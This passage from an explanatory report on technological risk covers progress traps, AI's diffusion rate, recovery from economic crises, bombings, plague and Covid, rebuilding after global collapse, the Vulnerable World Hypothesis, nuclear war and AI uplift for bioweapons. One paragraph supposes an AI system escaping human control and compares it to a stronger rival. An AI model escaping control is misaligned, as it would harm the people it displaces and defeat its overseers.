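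The three-masted ship counts as a success if the 24 technologies are scored only in the societies that invented or chose them, but it is associated with one of the worst population losses in history if they are scored wherever they had large effects. A base rate drawn only from the inventing or adopting societies is therefore too narrow for the question most people are asking.

Defeated societies also tend to disappear from the record. When the Native Land Court later settled tribal boundaries in New Zealand, it used those of 1840, after the musket wars had redrawn them. According to Te Ara, this made the redrawn boundaries law. Someone who studied only the court's map could miss the tribes that had lost their land.

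### Progress traps

Some technologies slowly harm the people who adopt them. Ronald Wright's *A Short History of Progress* (2004) calls this a progress trap, an innovation that solves one problem but creates another that the society can't or won't solve. Wright's first example is Stone Age hunting. Better weapons and methods brought more meat, until hunters had wiped out many of the largest animals and had to live on smaller and smaller game.

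Irrigation in Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, is a clearer case because some figures survive. River water carries a little salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates. Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams (1958) estimated from ancient records that grain yields fell from about 2,500 litres a hectare around 2400 BCE to about 900 around 1700 BCE. That is a drop of nearly two-thirds, but only about 0.15 per cent a year. Over a farmer's 25 working years, yields would have fallen by less than 4 per cent, much less than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one. By the time the decline was obvious, the population had grown to depend on irrigation and could not easily return to dry farming. Later scholars have disputed how much of the fall was due to salt.

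Wright's theory has a weakness similar to Kemp's, because almost every useful technology creates new problems and Wright gives no firm test for predicting which of them a society will fail to solve. DNA evidence has since undermined the story that Easter Island, one of his four main cases of collapse, crashed before European contact. Wright also accepts that Egypt and China farmed for thousands of years without ruining their soil.

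People have escaped some traps, including their reliance on chlorofluorocarbons. Chemists introduced these gases as safe refrigerants around 1930, and in 1974 other chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. Firms had substitutes to sell, which made the agreement much easier than giving up irrigation would have been in Sumer. One test for a trap is whether people can still replace the technology or do without it by the time they recognise the harm.

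### Whether AI is spreading faster

Most of the 24 technologies took decades or centuries to spread, which gave people time to adapt. Artificial intelligence has spread much faster. In August 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed American adults under 65 and found that about 55 per cent had used generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. This was less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, the first mass-market product of its kind. At a similar stage, about 20 per cent had used personal computers and 30 per cent the Internet. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

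These figures overstate how much has changed, because a person can try a chatbot on a phone they already own. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half by 1919, nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York. Much of the benefit came only when each machine had its own motor and engineers could rearrange the whole factory, as Bekar and colleagues describe. Firms are adopting AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau's survey found that about 18 per cent of American firms were using it at the start of 2026.

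A fairer comparison uses working time. Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers spent 4.1 per cent of their hours using generative AI in November 2024 and 5.7 per cent in August 2025. If the share keeps rising by 1.6 percentage points every nine months, it will reach half of all hours in about 2046. If it keeps growing by 39 per cent every nine months, it will get there in 2030. Those dates are 24 and 8 years after ChatGPT's release, so even the slower path is faster than the electric motor's. These are not forecasts, since two data points cannot show which curve is right, and hours spent with a tool are not the same as a share of factory power. Still, AI does seem to be spreading faster, by a factor of about 1.5 to 5.

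The speed of technological change matters because occupations can shrink partly through retirement. If a career lasts forty years, about 2.5 per cent of an occupation retires each year, so if nobody new joins, it can halve in 28 years without anyone losing a job (0.975^28 = 0.49). The number of British cotton handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to 43,000 in 1850, or 8 per cent a year, which was much faster than weavers would have retired. A technology that displaced workers in many occupations at once, as quickly as the power loom displaced weavers, could cause much wider hardship, even if average income kept rising.

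AI can also do more without people than any technology on the 2005 list. A steam engine or a printing press did only what its operators set it to do, whereas AI agents can now choose their own steps through long tasks, including writing and running software. The closest precedent for a capable system outside a society's control may be a stronger rival, and encounters with stronger rivals produced the worst losses in this comparison. The precedent is imperfect because the invaders of the Chatham Islands wanted land, and nobody knows whether an AI system that escaped human control would pursue a similar goal.

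## Measuring recovery from large shocks

A disaster becomes a collapse only if the losses last, so the case for continuity depends on how quickly and how fully societies rebuild. The best measurements come from the past 150 years, when many governments kept statistics. In that time, countries have usually regained their old level of output, sometimes after losing more than half of it. But other countries could still trade with them or lend to them, which might not be true after a global collapse.

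### Falls in output since 1870

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, searched national statistics for every fall of at least 10 per cent in output or consumer spending per person. They measured each fall from its peak to its lowest point, however many years that took. Two consecutive annual falls of 6 per cent therefore count as one crisis, because 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.88, a fall of about 12 per cent.

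| | Output per person | Consumer spending per person |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 36 | 24 |
| Crises | 152 | 95 |
| Average fall | 21% | 22% |
| Average time from peak to lowest point | 3.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Chance that a crisis starts in a normal year | 3.7% | 3.6% |

The last row shows the number of crises divided by the number of years outside a crisis (152/4,123 = 0.037 for output). A typical country could therefore expect a fall of this size about once every 27 non-crisis years.

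Eight economies lost half or more of their output per person, all around the Second World War. Output per person fell by 74 per cent in Germany and by 66 per cent in Greece and Taiwan. All eight were back above half of their old output within a decade. Since the war, the 21 richest countries in the data have had only six falls of 10 per cent or more, the largest being 16 per cent. Poorer countries have had 24 such falls, averaging 17 per cent.

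These figures probably understate the danger, because data are often missing for the worst years. Barro and Ursúa left out Malaysia and Singapore, which have no output data for much of the 1940s, and did not yet have good enough data for Russia.

Output takes an average of three and a half years to reach its lowest point in these crises, and much longer to recover. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić (2020), in *Recovery from Economic Disasters*, followed output for up to 60 years after 180 such crises in 38 countries. They estimated how far output was below where the country's normal growth would have put it in each year after a crisis began. The gap averaged 26 per cent after four years, 20 per cent after 20 years and 8 per cent after 53 years, and closed only after about 60 years.

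An economy can be above its pre-crisis level of output and still be far below its pre-crisis growth path. Suppose it normally grows by 2 per cent a year. Without a crisis, output would be 22 per cent higher after ten years. The average gap ten years after a crisis begins is also about 22 points, so output is roughly back where it started. A typical economy therefore takes about a decade to regain its old level, but more than half a century to regain its old path. People can correctly cite the same data to stress either continuity or lasting damage.

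Rich countries recovered faster. Twenty years after a crisis began, they were 13 per cent below their old path, while the others were 28 per cent below. The same researchers also studied 204 crises since the Second World War, almost all in poorer countries, and found a gap of 27 per cent after 20 years, so modern economic policy has not obviously sped up recovery there. They warn that the estimates don't prove that the crises caused the whole gap, since some countries may have been heading for slower growth anyway.

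Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) are more pessimistic about the very long run. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, they estimated that consumer spending falls by about 30 per cent over six years in a disaster, and that countries later regain only about half of the loss. It is hard to test whether the other half ever returns, because few countries have gone 60 years without another war or depression.

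### Cities after bombing

Bombed cities provide a cleaner test than national crises because the damage was sudden and came from outside. Davis and Weinstein (2001), in *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, studied about 300 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. American bombers targeted 66 of them and destroyed about half the built-up area in the typical target. Some cities lost as much as half their population, mostly because people fled. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1 per cent of residents.

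Davis and Weinstein tested whether the damage lasted by comparing the change in each city's share of the national population between 1940 and 1947 with the change afterwards. They used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of the wartime change that bombing had caused. Cities that had lost more then grew faster, and by 1960 the typical city had regained its old share. If the losses had been permanent, they would not have predicted later growth. After also allowing for growth before the war, Davis and Weinstein found that the cities had made up 76 per cent of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

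Reconstruction money explains little of the post-war growth of Japan's bombed cities. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55 and 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and the government's rebuilding subsidies accounted for less than one percentage point of that. Returning refugees explain much more, except in Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about a fifth of the residents. The bomb also destroyed almost every building within two kilometres of the centre, according to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, and left the centre the least densely populated part of the city. Yet Hiroshima returned to its pre-war growth trend, a little more slowly than other cities, and its centre is once again its main business district.

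The study measured each city's share of Japan's population, so it shows whether bombed cities caught up with the rest of Japan. It would have found no lasting effect even if the whole country had been permanently poorer. About four-fifths of the cities were also almost undamaged, and they could supply the bombed cities with food, materials and people.

Germany is a useful comparison because the Allies bombed cities in what became two countries with very different governments. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Broadstreet's review of this research, reports that city populations recovered in West Germany much as they did in Japan, but followed a different course in East Germany. Cities seem to recover from bombing more reliably when the economy around them works well.

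### Russia in the 1990s

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia kept its factories and most of its skilled workers but lost the system that had coordinated them. By World Bank figures, Russian output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998 and did not regain its 1990 level until about 2007. Life expectancy fell from 70 years in 1987 to 64 in 1994 and took until 2012 to recover. Men and colleagues (2003) estimated in the *British Medical Journal* that 2.5 to 3 million more middle-aged Russians died between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 death rates, a number equal to nearly 2 per cent of the population.

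Some of the lost output mattered little, because Soviet factories had made many goods that few people wanted, but the deaths can't be discounted in that way. Russia still has fewer people than in 1993, partly because of those deaths and partly because births fell.

Among other countries that abandoned central planning, Poland's output fell by less than a fifth and passed its 1989 level by the mid-1990s, helped by Western governments that cancelled about half of its debt to them. Ukraine lost more than half of its output and had not regained its 1990 level when Russia invaded in 2022. Losses and recovery times therefore vary widely around the average, and a country can go a full generation without regaining its old level of output.

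### The Black Death

The Black Death killed people but, unlike bombing, left buildings, fields and tools intact. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues (2015) estimate that England's population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351, a loss of 46 per cent. Plague kept returning, and by 1450 the population had fallen to about 1.9 million. It regained its 1348 level in the first half of the seventeenth century, more than 250 years after the first outbreak.

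Survivors did better than that long delay suggests. With fewer people sharing the same land, families left poor soil for good soil and turned ploughland over to sheep, and hundreds of villages disappeared permanently. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a labourer's wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague. Lords tried and failed to hold wages down by law, and serfdom gradually faded.

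Egypt lost a similar share of its people to England's but did much worse. The historian Stuart Borsch (2005) argues that its irrigation canals needed a large workforce to maintain them, so when villages emptied, the canals silted up and harvests shrank along with the population. In England, half as many people could still run a farm half the size, but a canal system stops working if only half of it is maintained. Modern power grids and water systems are much more like Egypt's canals than England's farms in this respect.

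### Covid-19

Covid-19 killed a far smaller share of people than the plague. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2 per cent of humanity. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and was above its 2019 level a year later. Global life expectancy fell by nearly two years between 2019 and 2021 and returned to about its 2019 level by 2022 or 2023, depending on the estimate.

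Some early figures were alarming mainly because statisticians reported them as annual rates. The American economy shrank at an annual rate of 32.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, which is how much it would have shrunk if the same fall had continued for a whole year. The fall over those three months was about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.671^(1/4)), and most of it was reversed in the next quarter. Output did fall by more than 10 per cent over the full year in a few countries, including Spain, where it fell by about 11 per cent and recovered by 2022.

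As in earlier crises, world output was slower to return to its pre-pandemic trend than to its pre-pandemic level. In 2023 the International Monetary Fund estimated that output was about 3 per cent below its pre-pandemic forecast. Average mathematics scores among 15-year-olds in rich countries also fell by more between 2018 and 2022 than between any earlier pair of consecutive rounds of the international PISA tests.

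### Why societies recover

| Shock | Share of people killed | Other losses | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed Japanese cities | About 1% on average | About half of the built-up area in targeted cities | 15 to 20 years, measured by share of population |
| Russia after 1990 | Nearly 2% | 40% of output | About 17 years for output, 25 for life expectancy |
| England after 1348 | 46% | Few buildings or tools | More than 250 years for population |
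| Covid-19 | About 0.2% | 3% of world output | About 1 year for output |

The table's four cases are too few to establish a law, but societies seem to replace buildings much faster than people. One reason is that a city can put up houses as fast as it can find materials and builders, whereas population can grow only as fast as families have children. Another is that the survivors know how to rebuild. Japan's engineers and teachers were mostly still alive in 1945, so the country did not have to reinvent steelmaking. Russia's engineers were alive too, but many of the firms and ministries that had organised their work were not functioning, which helps explain why Russia recovered more slowly than one would expect from its intact factories.

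Substitution also speeds recovery. English farmers used more land per worker after the plague, and office workers in 2020 replaced commuting with video calls. Substitution works best when what was lost has a rough equivalent, and Egypt's canals had none.

Trade can act as insurance, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food from one with a good harvest and pay later. If this worked well, consumer spending would fall less than output in a crisis. In the crises where Barro and Ursúa could compare the two, spending fell slightly more than output, by 14.6 per cent against 12.9 per cent in peacetime and by 31.8 per cent against 27.2 per cent for countries at war. When they smoothed the data to remove brief dips and some measurement errors, spending fell less than output in peacetime but still fell more in wartime. Military spending explains part of the wartime gap, since governments take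 over goods that households would have bought. Barro and Ursúa add that countries can rarely borrow much from abroad during a global conflict, when they most need to.

The scale of direct outside help is easy to exaggerate. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after 1945, was worth less than 3 per cent of the recipients' combined income while it lasted. Its timing mattered more than its size, because it paid for American food, fuel and machinery that Europe could not yet produce or afford. The aid depended on an undamaged American economy.

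### Recovery when nobody is left to help

Of these cases, the Black Death comes closest to a shock with no outside help available, since it struck most of Europe's trading partners within a few years. Europe's kingdoms survived it, which is evidence for continuity. But most Europeans then could feed themselves from the land around them, as could people in the prehistoric downturns. Kemp points out that most people today buy their food instead.

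The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered whether humanity would survive if modern food, water and power systems all failed at once. She estimated that it would almost certainly survive losing half its people, and very probably survive losing 90 per cent, which would leave about 800 million alive. Even if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people, she thought extinction within a generation was fairly unlikely.

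She first argues that the food left in shops, warehouses and grain stores would feed the survivors for somewhere between a year and a decade, during which they could learn to farm. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could still farm, at least 50 million people could still feed themselves (1 billion × 0.5 × 0.1).

Rodriguez also gives evidence against her own view. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, in places where the Inuit lived well, because they did not know how to hunt there. Explorers in Australia and Florida died in places with plenty of food. City-dwellers trying to grow food from seeds and a manual might do no better.

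To show why extinction would still be hard to reach, she supposes that 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99^800 = 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. In 80 groups of 100,000, with the same odds for each, it would be 45 per cent. As with the ten states that might all fail together, a shared cause would matter far more. A 5 per cent chance of a harvest failure that killed every group would make the risk of extinction at least 5 per cent. Nuclear war could cause such a failure, though probably not an equally severe one everywhere.

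Survival is a much lower bar than recovery. If 90 per cent of people died and the population then grew by 1 per cent a year, it would have to grow tenfold to return to its old size, which would take

ln(10) / ln(1.01) = 231 years

A population growing at 1 per cent a year would take 231 years to increase tenfold. At 2 per cent it would take 116 years, and at 0.5 per cent 462. One per cent is optimistic for people without modern medicine, but not absurd. The world's population grew from about 800 million in 1750 to 8 billion in 2022, an average of 0.85 per cent a year. If a famine or epidemic killed a fifth of people every hundred years, tenfold growth at 1 per cent would take about 300 years instead of 231.

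Recovery time also depends on how much people forget. Jehn (2024) divides the development of an industrial society into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming, from there to a developed pre-industrial society, and from that to industry. Survivors who kept farming and reading would have to repeat only part of this process.

#### Crops and fertiliser

In a 2019–2020 draft on rebuilding industry, Rodriguez argues that farming would be the easier part. People in several regions took up farming independently after the last ice age, so it evidently doesn't require rare luck, provided the climate is suitable. Seed banks hold traditional varieties that grow well without factory inputs. Manure supplies nitrogen, wood ash supplies potassium and crushed bones supply some phosphorus. With these methods and decent tools, one farm worker could support about five other people, which would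 free most of the population for other work.

However, these methods could not feed anything close to today's population. Factory-made nitrogen fertiliser supports roughly half of the world's food supply, so most deaths might come from hunger after the first disaster. Rodriguez has since published the draft with a warning that parts of it are probably wrong, and has become more worried that extreme warming could make farming far harder for a very long time.

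#### Coal and other fuels

A common worry is that nobody could repeat the Industrial Revolution because people have already burned the most accessible fuel. Britain mined very roughly 2 billion tonnes of coal between 1700 and 1850, so a second early industrial revolution would need around 0.2 per cent of the world's known reserves of about 1,000 billion tonnes. But those reserves are deposits that today's machines can mine profitably, and people with picks and horses could reach far less.

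In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that civilisation would probably recover even from a very severe collapse, but he treats the depletion of fossil fuels as one of the more serious threats to that recovery. This gives him a reason unrelated to warming to leave coal in the ground, since survivors might need it. Some very large deposits still lie close to the surface, including those now mined in open pits. Unlike Britain in 1750, survivors would also have more scrap steel from cities than they could use, and surviving wind turbines and hydroelectric dams to copy. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal from planted forests, so coal is not strictly necessary, though wood could support far less industry.

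#### Institutions

It is much harder to say whether survivors would rebuild the courts, schools and markets that let strangers work together on complicated projects. Historians disagree about why industrialisation began in eighteenth-century Britain. Some think Rome or Song-dynasty China, which produced large amounts of iron in the eleventh century, could have industrialised with a little more luck. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. If they are right, another society might not reproduce it for a long time.

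Rodriguez tries to express this uncertainty in numbers. She assumes that the conditions for industry arise at a constant rate, on average once in 10,000 years of farming, which puts the middle 90 per cent of outcomes between about 500 and 30,000 years. She guesses that survivors would industrialise 3 to 90 times faster because they would have books, tools and ruins to learn from, and reaches a central range of 100 to 3,700 years. A more pessimistic version, in which industry arises on average once in 90,000 years, gives 1,000 to 33,000 years. These estimates rest on one industrial revolution and a guess about how much the remains would help, and their combined range of 100 to 33,000 years is so wide that the recovery time is still largely unknown.

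From these figures she estimates a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance that humanity would eventually recover its technology. The calculation counts only natural threats, such as asteroids, which she puts at about 1 in 870,000 a year. It omits the survivors' own wars, leftover weapons and damaged climate, so the true chance is lower by an amount she does not estimate.

A rebuilt civilisation could also be worse than the old one. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) examines how collapse could affect humanity's long-term future. Institutions are central to this, because whoever controlled food and weapons after a collapse would be well placed to found the new states. East and West Germany show how much institutions can matter, since their people shared a language, schooling and recent history but had very different living standards after four decades. Survivors might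 also turn against science and technology, especially if they blamed them for the disaster, a danger covered in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

### Simulating collapse and recovery

Since nobody has observed a global collapse, some researchers simulate one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models ten possible futures over 1,000 years, from an authoritarian world short of resources to an egalitarian one with plenty. Technological civilisation was active for 38 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the future. In seven of the ten futures, it collapsed at least once in every run.

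Each simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades, regains part of its original stock and starts again. The future with the lowest score, a low-impact society called "Living with the Land", is simple enough to check by hand. It begins with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After a dormant century it gets back 60 units, which last 24 years, and the cycle repeats six times before the 1,000 years are up:

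(240 + 6 × 24) / 1,000 = 0.38

At the other end, two futures stay active for the whole period because the researchers assumed that they use no resources and face no risk of disaster. The results therefore follow almost directly from the inputs. The values governing collapse and recovery are assumptions about how different kinds of society would behave, and the paper states that they are "not based on empirical observation". The range of 38 to 100 per cent reflects these assumptions and is not a forecast.

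The simulation is more useful for comparing what might speed recovery. Across most of the futures, the share of resources a society regained after a collapse and the rate at which it used them up mattered most. The paper suggests that seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge could raise the share regained. But the fraction of technology that survived a collapse had almost no effect, because the model counts a society as active whenever it has resources, whatever it knows how to do. Japan's recovery after 1945 suggests that surviving knowledge does matter, since the country had few natural resources but a great deal of surviving knowledge.

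The model also assumes that recovery always happens, after an average dormant period of no more than 100 years, although Rodriguez's estimates on this question differ by a factor of several hundred.

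## Assessing technologies that could cause mass destruction

Survivors of past disasters usually had undamaged neighbours, but a disaster that struck every region at once would leave survivors with none. Technology could cause such a disaster most directly through a weapon or an accident that kills a large share of humanity within a few years, without the slow weakening that Tainter, Turchin and Kemp describe. Collapse here means Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity dead, or world output more than halved for over a decade. The chance that a disaster happens is separate from the chance that it reaches this threshold, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

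### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, but he credits this to luck more than good policy. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, any capable physics student could eventually have built one, and governments could hardly have banned those materials.

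The Vulnerable World Hypothesis is Bostrom's proposal that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

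| Type of vulnerability | How the destruction happens | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Type 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | A Cold War in which whoever struck first would survive | Global governance |
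| Type 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with policing to enforce it |
| Type 0 | A hidden danger causes an accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before first use |

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how experts could miss a danger. American scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to stay inert contributed to the explosion. Earlier calculations, in 1945, had correctly shown that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

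Bostrom thinks stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe, and prefers to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This would give more time, but he sees only two general solutions: policing good enough to catch anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind powerful states. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output.

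He writes almost nothing about the dangers of such a system, which he considers well known. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that anyone who searches for new benefits of strong governance should search equally hard for new harms. Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, because equally extreme cases can support the opposite conclusion. For example, a world government that nobody could remove might bring about the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

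Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn is too crude a model, because technologies depend on one another and researchers could map the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. He adds that oppressive regimes may produce some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so mass surveillance could increase the threat it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in a novel, and the historical evidence is mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, came out of Egypt's prisons more radical, but Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, grew up in democratic Japan.

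*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. Nielsen places most plausible views between the two. Much depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning methods that are simple, easy to carry out and immensely destructive. Their existence does not depend on physics alone, since whether a virus causes a pandemic, for example, also depends on how many people are already immune.

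Another weakness of the hypothesis as a guide to risk is that it sets no deadline, so no number of safe years could refute it, and it implies no particular probability for the next century. Estimating that probability requires examining particular technologies and the people who can use them.

### The arithmetic of access

Suppose that 1,000 people or groups could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 0.01 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

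1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent a year. With 100 actors it would be 1 per cent, and with 10,000 it would be 63 per cent. A technology can therefore become far more dangerous as it gets cheaper, even if its users are no more malicious than before.

The 0.01 per cent is an illustration, and independence is a strong assumption because all the actors rely on the same science. Suppose instead there is a 10 per cent chance that the method works at all, and each actor then has a 0.1 per cent chance a year. The average chance per actor is still 0.01 per cent, but the cumulative risk is 6.3 per cent after one year and never passes 10 per cent, whereas with independent actors it reaches 63 per cent within a decade.

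Reducing the number of malicious people may help less than the formula suggests. Bostrom treats a new weapon as roughly equally likely to let one user kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, a range of about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the number of malicious users prevents devastation only if the weapon is deadly enough for all of them to cause it but not for half of them to. Those weapons span only 0.3 of a power of ten, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent.

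It is unclear whether small groups are becoming deadlier. Hanson has not seen data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. In 2003 a lone arsonist killed 192 people on the underground in Daegu, South Korea, using petrol, an old technology. But a trend based on past attacks would not reveal the danger of a method that nobody has used yet.

### Nuclear war

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the risk depends much more on their crises and mistakes than on the number of actors. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. In 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live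 system. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House study, lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when someone came close to using a nuclear weapon.

People can read these incidents as evidence of luck or of checks that work. Even if each had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of all 13 ending safely would still have been about one in twenty (0.8^13 = 0.055). The incidents therefore rule out very high risks but not moderately high ones.

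In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the cryptographer Martin Hellman broke the risk of full-scale nuclear war into steps. He counted three events in fifty years that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962, a rate of 6 per cent a year, and assumed that a third of such events would lead to one. He then put the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use at 10 to 50 per cent, and gave the same range for the chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war.

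Low estimate: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

High estimate: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

One estimate of the risk of nuclear war is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, or 2 to 39 per cent a century. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled only wars that begin with a false alarm, and their ranges run from about 0.001 to 7 per cent a year. In 2019, Rodriguez averaged several published estimates and got about 1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.4 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. The 81 years without a nuclear war are evidence against only the highest of these rates.

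A nuclear war could fall far short of causing societal collapse. Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, estimated the famine that would follow wars of different sizes. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and the resulting cold and darkness would shrink harvests for years.

| Weapons used | Soot, millions of tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
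|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are based on the study's 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The three smaller wars resemble exchanges between India and Pakistan, and the largest resembles a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. By these figures, a regional war could pass the 15 per cent threshold.

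Critics dispute how much soot would rise that high. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos laboratory, simulated a fire after a 15-kiloton explosion and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains. The historical evidence is also mixed, since Hiroshima burned in a firestorm and Nagasaki did not.

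The famine estimates also assume that international trade stops and that farmers keep growing the same crops. Rivers and colleagues (2024) calculated that rationing, continued trade and a rapid switch to foods that need little sunlight could prevent most of the starvation, but this would require governments to cooperate just after a nuclear war. A large enough war might cause a collapse even if smoke didn't block the sun. The United States, Europe and Russia produce about half of world output, and bombing on that scale could halve it for more than a decade.

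New technology could make war more likely without making weapons more powerful. Bostrom points out that missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because neither side could hope to destroy them all in a first strike. A reliable way to track them would bring back the incentive to strike first. AI is less of a direct threat for now. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND concluded in 2025 that existing safeguards in command systems prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. They warned that this could change if states build AI into the decision to launch.

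### Engineered pathogens

A pathogen can spread by itself, so one small group could in principle do as much damage as a nuclear power. Knowledge and skill have been the main barrier. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make effective biological weapons. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

AI has made the knowledge needed for biological weapons easier to get. Götting and colleagues (2025) tested models on practical laboratory problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 got 44 per cent right, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25 per cent for people who had only the internet.

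Laboratory skill has changed less. The research group Active Site gave about 150 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, using either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A good written plan is therefore weak evidence that its author could carry it out. But today's models are much stronger, and trained biologists may gain more from them than novices do.

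Actual misuse is hard to measure because the same research can be used to protect people or to harm them. ABC News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The work could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. In the attack that the RAND researchers imagined, people would still plan and carry out the release, with help from AI.

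These studies measure skill, so none gives a yearly probability of an attack. Accidents are somewhat better documented. The influenza virus that spread in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, which suggests it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It killed perhaps 700,000 people.

Even a successful release would probably fall well short of causing a collapse. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million of the world's 1.8 billion people, or 3 per cent, a far larger share than Covid-19 did. The 15 per cent threshold is five times the 1918 toll. An engineered pathogen might be deadlier than any natural one, but nobody has shown how likely that is. England's government survived the Black Death, but medieval England did not depend on power grids that need skilled staff every day.

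### AI and cyberattacks

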